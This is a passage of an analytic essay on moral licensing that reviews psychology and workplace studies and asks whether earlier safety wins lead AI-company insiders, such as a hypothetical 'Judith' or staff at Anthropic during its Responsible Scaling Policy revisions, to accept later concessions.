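The foot-in-the-door experiments also pose a problem for the reputation explanation. One person typically asks another for a favour face to face or by telephone, so participants know that somebody will learn how they respond. Yet Ferguson and colleagues found strong consistency in these experiments rather than licensing, so observation can't be sufficient for licensing. Perhaps refusing a direct request is embarrassing in a way that a private choice on a questionnaire is not, but then proponents of the reputation explanation need to specify which kinds of observation produce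 licensing and which produce consistency.

These findings do not show that observation causes licensing, because the original researchers did not randomly assign people to be watched or left alone. Experiments with an experimenter in the room may differ from the rest in their tasks, their participants or when they were run. Rotella and colleagues acknowledge this and say they had too few studies to test combinations of features.

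One experiment could settle the matter better than another meta-analysis. Researchers would randomly assign people to do a good deed or a neutral task, and to complete both parts of the study either alone or in front of the same observer. If the true effect is 0.51 under observation and zero in private, about 480 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, fewer than took part in the 11 experiments combined. If the effect under observation is only 0.22, the lowest of Rotella and colleagues' estimates, the study would need about 2,600.

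## Does licensing appear at work and in everyday life?

Judith spent months winning her rule, and she will decide about the short test among people she works with every day. Few laboratory experiments resemble her situation. Bollich and colleagues (2015) warn that people may behave differently in a laboratory than in everyday life. Researchers who have studied phone diaries, household meters and companies have found several patterns that resemble licensing, but few could show that a good deed caused the later lapse.

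### Good and bad deeds in the same day

For *Morality in everyday life*, Hofmann and colleagues (2014) prompted 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada on their phones five times a day for three days. Each time, participants said whether they had committed, been the target of, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour. They sent 13,240 reports, of which 29% described a moral or immoral event.

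People who reported doing a good deed were more likely than average to report a bad one later that day, and less likely to report another good one. Pacific Standard's *Searching for Everyday Morality* puts the rise in bad deeds at about 4% and the fall in good deeds at about 5%, but it is unclear whether these are percentage points or proportional changes. If people had a 10% chance of reporting a bad deed on an average day, a rise of four percentage points would take it to 14%. That is an effect of about 0.21 standard deviations, similar to the laboratory averages before correction for publication bias. A proportional rise of 4% would take it only to 10.4%, an effect of about 0.02 standard deviations.

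Hofmann and colleagues did not assign anyone to do a good deed, so they can't show that one act caused the other. Their result probably isn't due to some people noticing more moral events, good and bad, than others, because those people should have reported more good deeds later in the day, not fewer. A better rival explanation is that people who have just been generous judge themselves more strictly for a while, and report a sharp remark they would otherwise have forgotten. Bollich and colleagues consider self-reports an inadequate substitute for measuring what people actually do.

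The diaries may also have underestimated a real effect. Hofmann and colleagues signalled people five times over twelve hours and asked each time about the past hour, so the diaries covered at most five of those hours. They must have missed many good deeds and counted some people who had done one as having done none. They also measured only what people did later the same day, whereas Judith won her rule last year.

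### Saving water and using electricity

*For better or for worse?* (Tiefenbeck, Staake, Roth and colleagues, 2013) measured behaviour directly, following 154 apartments in one housing complex for about ten weeks. Residents who received weekly feedback on their water consumption used 6.0% less water, but their electricity use rose by 5.6% compared with a control group. The rise is more surprising because washing machines and dishwashers use both water and electricity, so running them less to save water should also have reduced electricity use.

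Tiefenbeck and colleagues rule out that residents used the money they saved on water to buy extra electricity. They describe the result as consistent with moral licensing but do not establish the psychological process behind it. Alternatively, thinking about water may have distracted residents from electricity, or people who took shorter showers in hot weather may have cooled down with air conditioning instead.

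In *Testing for Spillovers in Resource Conservation*, Goette and Lim (2025) ran a much larger preregistered trial in four university residences in Singapore. The roughly 2,200 residents did not know they were in an experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 257 bathrooms to different treatments. In some, the shower heads changed from green to red as a person used more water. This feedback reduced water use by 15.9%. Air-conditioning use, which averaged 3.6 hours a day, rose by only about one minute.

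Goette and Lim say they can rule out an effect as small as 12 minutes a day. Their standard error gives a slightly wider 95% interval, from 12 minutes less to 14 minutes more, which is an increase of at most 6.5%. If air conditioning accounted for half of the electricity in Tiefenbeck's apartments and for all of the extra use, its use there must have risen by about 11%, which is still well outside this interval.

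Two features of the trial may have made licensing less likely. Residents paid for air conditioning by the minute, which may have left them little reason to change how much they used, and someone who cuts a shower short because a light turned red may not feel she has done anything good. But other trials don't support licensing much better. Goette and Lim describe three trials since 2021 in which people encouraged to save water also saved energy, though in one this happened only in summer, in another only among households that already used water efficiently, and in the third only for heating.

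One of their own results looks more like licensing. In another group of bathrooms, a poster ranked each bathroom's recent water use against that of others. Residents of a typical bathroom then used 1.3 litres less per shower. Those in heavy-use bathrooms (the 10th percentile) used 3.9 litres less, while those in thrifty ones (the 90th percentile) used 1.2 litres more. That increase is uncertain by roughly two litres either way, so the evidence that thrifty residents responded less to the poster is stronger than the evidence that they used more water.

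Goette and Lim's comparison is useful because it is between thrifty bathrooms that received a ranking and thrifty bathrooms that did not. It is as if two Judiths had the same win, and the head of product congratulated only one of them before asking both for the shorter test.

However, the poster also showed residents what other people did, and those who learned that they used less than others may have moved towards the norm. Judith might do the same if she heard that competitors test for only two weeks. Moving towards a norm would not explain a change in air-conditioning use, because these residents had learned nothing about it. After seeing their ranking, residents of thrifty bathrooms tended to use less air conditioning, which is the opposite of licensing, though the result was only marginally significant.

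### Managers and helpful employees

Lin, Ma and Johnson (2016), in *When ethical leader behavior breaks bad*, tracked a total of 172 supervisors over consecutive days in two studies. Supervisors' abusive behaviour towards subordinates increased after a day on which they had shown more ethical leadership. Their feelings of having earned moral credit and of being mentally exhausted both statistically accounted for part of the link.

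This is some of the most direct evidence for moral credits, because most researchers infer the feeling of credit from what people do. Following the same people from day to day also helps separate the effect of a good deed from differences in character. If a supervisor is harsher on Tuesday than on Monday, for example, her usual temperament can't explain the change.

But events at work can explain why abuse follows ethical leadership. Suppose a supervisor learns on Monday that an employee has falsified a report. She spends the day talking to the team about honesty, and on Tuesday, still angry, she humiliates the employee. The falsified report causes both the ethical leadership and the abuse, and she may feel righteous and tired in between. Lin and colleagues did not randomly assign supervisors to lead ethically on some days and not on others, so they can't rule this out.

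Exhaustion is a separate problem for the licensing explanation, because a tired person can snap at someone without feeling entitled to. If exhaustion explained most of the study's result, we could learn little from it about Judith, whose fight over the rule ended last year.

Klotz and Bolino argued in a 2013 theoretical paper that employees who help colleagues or take on work outside their job description may come to feel they have earned the right to break rules. In 2017 Yam, Klotz and colleagues tested a narrower version of this idea in two field studies and an online experiment. They found that employees who felt pressured into helping came to feel entitled, and that this entitlement was associated with more misconduct towards colleagues and the organisation.

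The field studies can't establish cause, and resentment is a plausible rival explanation even for the experiment, because someone whose boss pressures her into unpaid extra work may want to get even. The finding also doesn't apply well to Judith, because nobody pressured her to fight for the rule. And if she felt the company owed her something, she would have more reason to refuse its request than to grant it.

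### When the company does the good deed

In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni ran an experiment to test whether a firm's good deeds affect its workers' honesty. They set up a firm, hired more than 1,500 people, and introduced corporate social responsibility (activities intended to benefit society) for some of them. This increased the number of workers who shirked their main duties by 24%, an increase equivalent to going from 25 workers in every 100 to 31.

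Because this was an experiment on people doing a real job, it is better evidence of cause than the surveys of managers. It shows that introducing social responsibility changed what workers did, but not why. List and Momeni say the pattern across their treatments fits moral licensing, but workers might also have concluded that a charitable employer would be lenient, or resented seeing money go to good causes instead of wages.

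The firm did the good deed, much as the group did in Kouchaki's experiments, so a company's public commitments to safety might also license its staff. But shirking harms the employer, whereas accepting a shorter test gives the employer what it wants.

In *License to Ill*, Ormiston and Wong (2013) used archival data on 49 Fortune 500 firms to study conduct that harms people outside management. According to Nealon's University of California account of the study, firms with a record of socially responsible behaviour were more likely to behave irresponsibly afterwards. The tendency was stronger in firms whose chief executives tried to project a moral image.

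Ormiston and Wong attribute this to moral credits that executives earn through their firms' good works. The role of the chief executive's public image would fit the reputation explanation. But the data are observational. Executives who expect trouble may invest in good works to protect the firm, much as people in the experiments by Merritt, Effron and colleagues sought credentials before an expected lapse. Journalists and campaigners may also watch firms with a responsible image more closely, and so uncover more of their wrongdoing.

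Accounts of famous scandals have the same weaknesses. *CSR, moral licensing and organizational misconduct*, a conceptual review, discusses Volkswagen and Enron. Volkswagen had publicised its efforts to make its cars greener before its misconduct became a scandal, and Enron's chief executive, Kenneth Lay, had become a leading philanthropist. Writers choose such cases because they ended in scandal. To learn whether good deeds made scandal more likely, we would also need to count the firms that gave generously and behaved well, and those that did neither.

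### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

Some experiments suggest that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. Judith, for example, might own shares in her company and tell the board so before recommending the two-week test. Her disclosure seems honest, and the board can take her interest into account. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure of this kind.

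In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had advisers help other people estimate the value of jars of coins. The advisers had better information, but some of them earned more when the estimates were high, while the estimators earned more for being accurate. Advisers with this conflict of interest exaggerated more when the experimenters disclosed it than when they hid it. Estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for the exaggeration, so disclosure could leave them worse off.

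The experiment gives good evidence that disclosure caused the extra bias in this setting. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may have felt morally licensed because the other person had fair warning, or may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected. Suppose an adviser wants a client to guess $18. If she expects him to trust her, she says $18. If she expects him to take a quarter off anything she says, she has to say $24. Her advice becomes more biased without any change in what she thinks is right.

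In a follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), the same researchers examined both mechanisms and again treated licensing as one way disclosure can backfire. But even if advisers do feel licensed, this is an unusual kind of moral licence, because the adviser hasn't necessarily done anything good, and in the 2005 experiment she did not choose to disclose. She would feel free because she thinks the client knew what he was getting. An insider could feel something similar if she recorded her doubts about a short test in a memo and then approved the test.

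Later research has produced mixed results. Sah and Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* that both mandatory and voluntary disclosure lead advisers to avoid conflicts of interest. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since a disclosure rule could discourage people from taking on a conflict while making those who keep one more biased. Under such a rule, Judith might sell her shares before anyone asked her about the test.

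Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, again used jars of coins but gave advisers a reputation to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make conflicts of interest worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers have to compete for clients. Reputation seems relevant to insiders, who deal with the same colleagues repeatedly, but those colleagues can't take their business elsewhere as clients can.

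Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory results are mixed, with some suggesting that feedback, sanctions and social norms reduce the harmful effects of disclosure. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain is defending a finding he helped to establish, but the objection is reasonable. If Judith's shares influenced her view of the two-week test, she might not notice, and the board would have no obvious lie to detect.

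### Which studies come closest to an insider's decision?

The workplace and adviser studies differ from Judith's case in who did the good deed and who suffered from the later behaviour:

| Study | Earlier act | Later behaviour | Who bears the harm | Did researchers randomly assign the earlier act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | A supervisor's ethical leadership | Abusive behaviour the next day | Subordinates | No |
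| Yam and colleagues | An employee's help, given under pressure | Misconduct | Colleagues and the employer | Only in the online experiment |
| List and Momeni | The firm's social responsibility | Shirking | The employer | Yes |
| Ormiston and Wong | The firm's social responsibility | Irresponsible conduct | Employees, customers or the public | No |
| Cain and colleagues (2005) | Disclosure by the experimenters | More biased advice | The person advised | Yes |
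| Judith | Winning a six-week test | Accepting a two-week test | Possibly the public | No |

The study by Lin and colleagues is the closest to Judith's working life because it followed people with real authority who had done the good deeds themselves. But losing one's temper is very different from agreeing to a policy after thinking about it, and next-day effects are little evidence of how a win from last year would affect someone now.

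The disclosure experiments come closest to the decision to accept a compromise. Advisers made a professional judgement and stood to gain by slanting it, while the harm fell on someone else. Random assignment makes the causal evidence strong. But the experiments don't include an earlier achievement, since disclosing a conflict of interest is not like fighting for a safety rule.

Goette and Lim's study of ranked bathrooms is the closest match to Judith's case in another respect, because the earlier record and the later behaviour both concerned water use, just as Judith's two decisions concern the same thing. But the residents had done little to earn their ranking, and they gave up nothing they had fought for when they used another litre of water.

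None of these researchers studied a professional who got a policy adopted and later had to decide whether to weaken it, or compared such a person with someone who had inherited the policy.

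## Do earlier safety wins lead insiders at AI companies to accept later concessions?

Nobody appears to have tested this. A short search found no survey, experiment or interview study on moral licensing among AI company staff, and no essay or forum post applying the idea to them, although a longer search might find one.

*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that working long hours for a for-profit AI company, surrounded by people on similar pay, harms a person's judgement about safety. It adds that managers can order staff to do research they never signed up for, and that staff who refuse can lose their jobs. But these pressures would affect an employee with no earlier safety wins as much as one who had some, so they are alternative explanations for later concessions rather than examples of moral licensing.

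We have no direct data, so the best we can do is look at a company that made a safety commitment, achieved something with it and later gave part of it up. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this with its Responsible Scaling Policy and published its reasons.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic adopted the policy in September 2023, describing it as a public commitment that would evolve over time (Anthropic, 2023). If a model gained dangerous capabilities, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level or ASL. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards could not keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement addressed to the British government's plans, described this commitment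 to pause as perhaps the most notable part of the policy. The commitment remained in May 2025, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) ruled out training or releasing catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The strictest safeguards are now among the recommendations, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. It still promises to delay very capable models if it has a significant lead over every competitor and cannot show that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or if all competitors with similarly capable models have strong safety measures and its own are weaker.

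Anthropic also took on new duties. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. For the most capable models, it requires outside reviewers to examine any heavily redacted report.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. And a single company might be unable to achieve the safeguards the old policy required for future models. In the policy itself, Anthropic added that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the industry's pace. An executive made the same point to *TIME*, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

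Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, puts more weight on flaws in the old policy's design. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he says the old rules were distorting Anthropic's risk assessments. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced the company to pause or slow down, so he saw enormous pressure to conclude that no model had. He doesn't think his colleagues made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

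Karnofsky also believes the old policy made Anthropic's models more resistant to jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards, because many busy teams had to cooperate on a goal that some would otherwise have ignored. One commenter on his post guessed that ten hours of effort would defeat the safeguards on any model. A researcher who had tested them replied that getting past the biological safeguards had taken about 40 person-hours, and that the weakness he used no longer existed.

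### A broken promise or a revision?

The critics mainly complain that Anthropic broke its word. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Another says that people relied on the policy when choosing careers.

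Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, though he accepts that the company gave people the impression of a binding promise. He is surprised to have seen so few specific examples of people relying on it. GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also describes the original policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

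If Monin and Miller's account of licensing is right, a good safety record would have made version 3.0 easier to accept for employees who saw it as an overdue revision, but harder for those who saw it as a broken promise.

Other critics think the policy was never much of a commitment. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf says that Anthropic is dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, said he had never believed in the policy. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's essay asked where Yudkowsky had called it empty in advance. If these critics are right, the policy was not much of a safety win, but it could still have licensed the people who worked on it to accept later concessions if they thought they had done something good.

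### Why the sequence cannot reveal a felt credit

This sequence would be an example of moral credit only if someone thought the change was wrong but accepted it because earlier achievements made them feel entitled to. The published documents don't describe anyone like that, but record what the company decided and how it defended the decision.

They also lack a comparison case, because no company otherwise like Anthropic faced the same competitors and politics without earlier safety wins. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies, but they differ from Anthropic in too many other ways to serve as controls.

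The people who made the original commitment and the people who dropped it were not all the same. Mowshowitz points out that Karnofsky did not work at Anthropic when the company made its commitments. In this he resembles the second Judith, who inherited her rule. But in 2023 he had helped METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, develop and promote the idea behind such policies, so he had his own record of safety work.

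Karnofsky's account of his motives doesn't fit moral credits either. He describes himself as "affirmatively excited" about the new policy and thinks it will reduce risk more effectively. On that account he gave up nothing he wanted to keep, so there was no concession for moral credits to excuse. Moral credentials could have made the change look right to him, but so could sound reasoning. We can't tell from his sincerity which it was, and nothing public suggests that his record influenced him.

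He also says that many people reluctantly accept that the change was necessary but feel sad about it, which is closer to Judith's attitude. He does not say how many of them work at Anthropic, or whether those who do had any earlier safety wins there.

The order of events is another problem for the licensing explanation. Karnofsky began pushing for the new policy in February 2025, a month after he joined Anthropic full-time. The company didn't introduce its ASL-3 safeguards, which include the protection against jailbreaks, until that May, so they can't have licensed his original proposal unless he was already counting on them.

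An earlier change to the policy has the same timing problem. In 2023 Anthropic committed to writing the ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3. In March 2025 it dropped a similar commitment, to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below, saying that keeping it would add unnecessary complexity. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It introduced the ASL-3 safeguards that same month, so the March concession came before the win.

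Some critics objected to the changes on the Effective Altruism Forum. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accepts that Anthropic changed its original commitment but asks whether the company technically broke it. Anthropic had applied ASL-3 safeguards to its new model as a precaution, without establishing that the model needed them.

Licensing might still explain a concession that comes before a win, if people felt licensed by good deeds they planned to do. But if a win can license concessions made either before or after it, almost any sequence of events will fit the hypothesis.

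An experiment with staff would be more informative than policy documents. Researchers could recruit safety staff from several companies and ask a random half to describe a safety measure they had helped win, and the other half to describe a routine task. Everyone would then say in private whether they would accept a particular concession. Their answers would be hypothetical, but the two groups would differ only in whether they had just thought about a win.

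### Other explanations and what they predict

At least five other explanations could account for an insider who wins something and later gives ground. Each predicts something that licensing does not:

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Moral licensing | People with wins of their own accept the concession more readily than similar colleagues without them |
| Changed beliefs about competitors | People with and without wins change their minds together, and change back if competitors slow down |
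| An exchange | Acceptance depends on what the company offers in return, and drops if the company doesn't deliver |
| Pay and loyalty | Acceptance rises with a person's financial stake and attachment to the company, whatever she has won |
| Departure of objectors | The staff as a whole become more accepting, but no individual changes her mind |
| Loss of influence | Insiders still object in private, but can no longer stop the decision |

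A change in beliefs would explain the terms of version 3.0 fairly well. Anthropic dropped the promise to pause regardless of what others do, but kept a promise to delay when it is ahead or when its competitors are also being careful. Licensing gives no reason to expect that pattern, though a company looking for an excuse might have written the same terms. Beliefs about things other than competitors were also involved. Karnofsky says he never thought a careful company should slow down alone, and that he learned how hard it is to write good binding commitments. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee who had defended the old policy, says in the LessWrong discussion that it depended on governments turning such policies into law, which he now considers extremely unlikely.

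Karnofsky argues that the new roadmap could not have worked alongside the old policy, because staff would have had two incompatible plans for what to work on. If so, insiders who valued the roadmap had a reason to give up the commitment to pause. Giving it up for that reason would be an exchange for what the company will do, rather than moral licensing, which depends on what the insider has already done.

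By its own assessment, Anthropic has delivered at least one of the roadmap's goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks. The goal was to match everything found by the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Delivering it shows only that insiders could reasonably have expected something in return for accepting the change, since they may have accepted it for other reasons.

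**Pay and loyalty.** A commenter in the same discussion was astonished that people wrote so much about the new policy without mentioning how much money senior figures stood to make when Anthropic went public. Anthropic has since announced a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Even with good data about individuals, the effect of money would be hard to separate from licensing. People who joined early have had more time to achieve safety wins, but they probably also own more shares and have closer friends at the company. If they accepted concessions more readily than newcomers did, any of these could be the reason.

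Anthropic's policy documents don't record which employees objected to version 3.0 or whether any of them left. Karnofsky says people inside the company debated whether the roadmap would be as powerful as the old commitments. Under the new policy, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy propose changes and the board approves them, so most insiders have no vote. Someone who stays after losing an argument may therefore look from outside like someone who agreed. Karnofsky, however, had enough influence to lead the change.

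In November 2026, however, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause applies to releases, whereas the old commitment also covered training. Moral licensing gives no reason to expect such a pause. Moral compensation might explain it if people at Anthropic regretted giving up the old commitment, but new evidence of danger could explain it too. The company may also have wanted to set an example. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for AI legislation and lists voluntary steps that Anthropic has taken towards them.

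### How insiders differ from people in the experiments

Some of the differences between Judith's situation and the experiments make licensing more likely in her case, and others make it less likely.

She took the job because she cares about safety, which is the clearest reason to expect her to act consistently. But the experimental evidence is mixed on whether caring about a cause protects people from licensing.

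High stakes also make insiders more likely to act consistently, provided they recognise those stakes. Saying that an imaginary cement job suits a man harms nobody, but if Judith believes that a two-week test could miss a capability that gets people killed, she will find it hard not to see agreeing to it as wrong. The company may also lose a great deal of money if it launches late, but that puts pressure on everyone, whether or not they have had an earlier safety win.

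Expert knowledge can make licensing more or less likely. Experts see more easily what a concession would mean, but they are also better at finding respectable arguments for it. Which matters more probably depends on how clear the technical question is. Anthropic says that its biological tests can't establish whether the risk from a model is low or high, even after it supported a long laboratory trial. When the evidence is that unclear, an expert can choose between several defensible readings, and her record may reassure her that choosing the lenient one is not careless. Expertise therefore favours licensing when the evidence is unclear and consistency with past conduct when it is clear.

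The best reason to expect licensing here is that colleagues are watching, since Rotella et al. found it mainly among people under direct observation. But those people were watched by an experimenter they would probably never meet again. Judith's colleagues will remember what she agreed to, and some who also joined the company to make it safer may ask why she gave way.

Group decisions could give a moral licence to people who had no part in the win, as Kouchaki's experiments suggest, or they could prevent licensing. A group usually includes people who feel no pride in the win, and it may take only one of them to point out what the others would rather not discuss. Licensing is therefore more likely when everyone in the group shares the credit and nobody has much reason to object.

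Insiders also face the same kind of decision repeatedly, whereas most experiments measure one choice a few minutes after the good deed. The changelog in the July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions in less than three years. If insiders are spending moral credit and stop winning safety improvements, the credit should eventually run out, and their later choices should become more consistent with their earlier good deeds. This should not happen if they are relying on moral credentials, which are not used up. A long series of concessions could also arise without any earlier win, through negative consistency, in which each concession makes the next feel more normal.

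No experiment has measured how strong each of these differences is in a workplace like Judith's, so nobody can add them up. But we can work out how much licensing would matter if it were as strong among insiders as it was in various experiments.

### How many concessions could licensing explain?

The following is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that 100 insiders each have a safety win, and that 40 of them would accept a certain concession even without it. Their readiness to accept follows a bell curve, and anyone whose readiness is above a fixed point accepts. For 40% to be above that point, it must lie 0.25 standard deviations above the average. If their wins make all of them readier to accept by d standard deviations, the share who accept is

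Φ(d − 0.25)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The results for four effect sizes from the experiments and meta-analyses are:

| Effect (d) | Where the figure comes from | Number who accept | Number who accept because of their win | Share of acceptances due to licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Corrected estimate for unobserved people | 40 | 0 | None |
| 0.15 | Many Labs 3 | About 46 | About 6 | About 13% |
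| 0.31 | Blanken and colleagues, before correction for publication bias | About 52 | About 12 | About 23% |
| 0.51 | Corrected estimate for people under direct observation | About 60 | About 20 | About 33% |

Even with the largest effect, two-thirds of those who accepted would have accepted anyway, so Judith's earlier win is probably not why she agreed to the short test.

The last two columns depend on the assumption that a win makes nobody less willing to accept a concession. That may well be false, since some insiders would probably become more protective of what they had won. Suppose that with an effect of 0.15, wins made ten people accept who would otherwise have refused, and four refuse who would otherwise have accepted. There would still be 46 acceptances, but licensing would explain ten of them, or about 22%. Similarly, the average effect could be zero because licensing in some people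 cancelled out consistency in others.

Departures could raise acceptance by the same amount without any licensing. If earlier wins had no effect on anyone, 40 of 100 employees would still accept a concession and 60 would refuse. If 23 of those 60 then left the company, 40 of the remaining 77 would accept, which is 52%, the same as with a licensing effect of 0.31. Researchers who surveyed staff before and after the departures could not tell the two explanations apart unless they followed individuals.

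The share of acceptances that licensing explains also depends on how many insiders would accept without an earlier win. With an effect of 0.31, licensing would explain about 9% of acceptances if 80 of the 100 insiders would have accepted anyway, and about 40% if only ten would have. So licensing could explain the largest share for concessions that nearly everyone would otherwise refuse. But nearly all insiders are likely to refuse a concession when it is plainly wrong, and most versions of the theory predict no licensing in those cases.

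## When is an earlier win a good reason to accept a concession?

Judith's win could make her readier to accept the short test and also give her a good reason to. She might owe something in return for the six-week rule, or winning it might have taught her how much influence she has or changed her standing with colleagues. But she might only feel that she has earned some leeway, which has no bearing on whether two weeks is enough.

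### What a win can change

Suppose Judith got the rule by promising the head of product that he could shorten one test if competition forced him to. She then owes him something. Margalit (2006), in *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace*, traces "compromise" to "co-promise" and describes compromise as cooperation based on mutual promises. But Judith must have made the promise before he made his request, and the promise must cover what he is asking for. If she decides only now that the rule was half of a bargain, she owes him nothing, because he never agreed to that bargain.

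Even a real promise has limited force when other people bear the risk. Margalit describes Britain and France at Munich in 1938 as compromising at the expense of Czechoslovakia, which was not a party to the agreement. The people a dangerous model could harm are not parties to Judith's agreement either.

Last year's win is also evidence that management may give way again over something more important, so Judith has more reason to protect her working relationship with them. But for the same reason, management might give way over the two-week test. If she cites her win to show that her influence is worth keeping, she should also raise her estimate of what she could get by refusing.

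A win can also change how much dissent colleagues will tolerate. Hollander (1958), in *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*, proposed that a group's favourable impressions of a member determine how far she can depart from its expectations before it punishes her. He called this allowance idiosyncrasy credit. People earn it by being good at the group's work, by having other qualities the group values and by conforming early on. They lose it by defying expectations, and when it runs out the group stops regarding them as members. Hollander used the idea to explain how leaders can both follow a group's norms and change them, by conforming first and using the credit later.

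Other people grant idiosyncrasy credit, so Judith can't increase it by thinking well of herself, and she has a separate amount with each group. The product team wants to launch on time, so refusing the short test uses up credit with them. If last year's fight used up most of it, she has a legitimate reason to accept, because another refusal might leave her unable to stop something worse. But if the win earned her the team's respect, she can refuse with less risk. With this group, a good record makes the concession easier to resist, the opposite of what moral licensing predicts.

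Judith's safety colleagues expect her to defend the rule, so accepting the concession would use up credit with them. Her record might have earned her enough credit for that. But Hollander thought leaders had little freedom to defy the expectations attached to their own role, and protecting tests is Judith's job.

Hollander's paper is theoretical, and he conceded that it is only roughly true that people have a single balance and know what it is. Later research has complicated the link between standing and freedom to deviate. Phillips (2001) describes a series of studies in which people of middling status conformed most, while those at the top and bottom felt freer to deviate. Prato, using data on American symphony orchestras from 1918 to 1969, proposes that this pattern applies only to people whose ascribed status, such as that from their background, is high.

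A feeling of credit, the surplus in Nisan's moral balance, is different from all of these. It creates no obligation to anyone, gives Judith no information about management and doesn't affect what her colleagues will tolerate. The short test is just as likely to miss a dangerous capability whether or not she feels she has earned some leeway.

### Can good acts offset wrongs?

Judith might argue that her feeling of credit is justified because good acts can make up for bad ones. *Can we offset immorality?* (Askell, 2016) gives the example of someone who promises to attend a friend's game, has to work late and offers to make up for it with dinner. Philosophers call this moral offsetting, by analogy with carbon offsetting.

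Foerster, in *Moral Offsetting*, distinguishes the claim that a good act can make an otherwise wrong act permissible from the claim that it can stop the act from making the person morally worse overall, even if the act stays wrong. His main example is Jeff, who eats meat but gives an extra $200 a year to animal charities, having calculated that this prevents as much harm to animals as his diet causes.

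Foerster counts a good act as an offset only if it meets three conditions:

- The bad act still does harm when the good act accompanies it.
- The person could have done the good act without the bad one.
- The person does the good act in order to offset the bad one.

Judith's win fails the last condition, because she fought for the rule to improve testing and not to pay for a shorter test later.

Dropping that condition would not help her much. Some moral theories, such as actualist consequentialism, allow offsetting. This theory compares what would happen if someone acted with what would happen if she did not. If Jeff would stop making the extra donation once he gave up meat, eating meat and donating is no worse for animals than doing neither, so the theory permits it. But refusing the short test would not undo the good that Judith's rule did last year, so on this theory that good can't count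 in favour of accepting.

Judith has a better case under global satisficing consequentialism, which permits anything a person does as long as her actions over a lifetime do enough good in total. Last year's win adds to Judith's total. In *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, John, Askell and Wilkinson object to a related theory, which permits any act that leaves the world above a fixed level of goodness, because it would permit something appalling in a good enough world. The same objection applies here, since global satisficing consequentialism would permit a person to do something appalling if her life still did enough good in total.

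John and colleagues imagine an arsonist who burns down a house with a family of six inside, then pays for fire-safety work that prevents at least as many deaths elsewhere. He still clearly acts wrongly. They argue that, on standard non-consequentialist theories, a later act can make the first one permissible only by preventing its harm altogether, which helping other people does not do.

John and colleagues also give a general argument against offsets that help people other than the victims. If a good act can offset one wrong, some better act should be able to offset a slightly worse wrong. Repeating this step often enough leads to an offset for arson. Avoiding that conclusion requires a precise point at which wrongs become too serious to offset, and they find such a point implausible. A defender of offsetting could reply that small steps cause the same trouble for any vague word. Some people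 are tall and others are not, even though nobody can name the exact height at which a person becomes tall.

Chan and Crummett (2019), in *Moral Indulgences*, think some offsets are permissible, such as buying a large carbon offset after polluting more than one's fair share. They distinguish these from impermissible offsets by asking whether everyone could act on the same principle. Judith's principle would do badly by that standard if insiders generally gave back nearly as much safety as they had won.

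Judith's best argument may come from *Offsetting Harm* (Deigan, 2021), which defends adding to a harm if one also reduces that same harm by at least as much. In its example, someone adds a weight to the scale of a machine that hurts a person, but takes a different weight off. Judith could say that her rule reduced the danger from her company's models by more than the short test adds to it. But the rule protected people from last year's models, which does nothing to reduce the risk that the short test creates with the next one.

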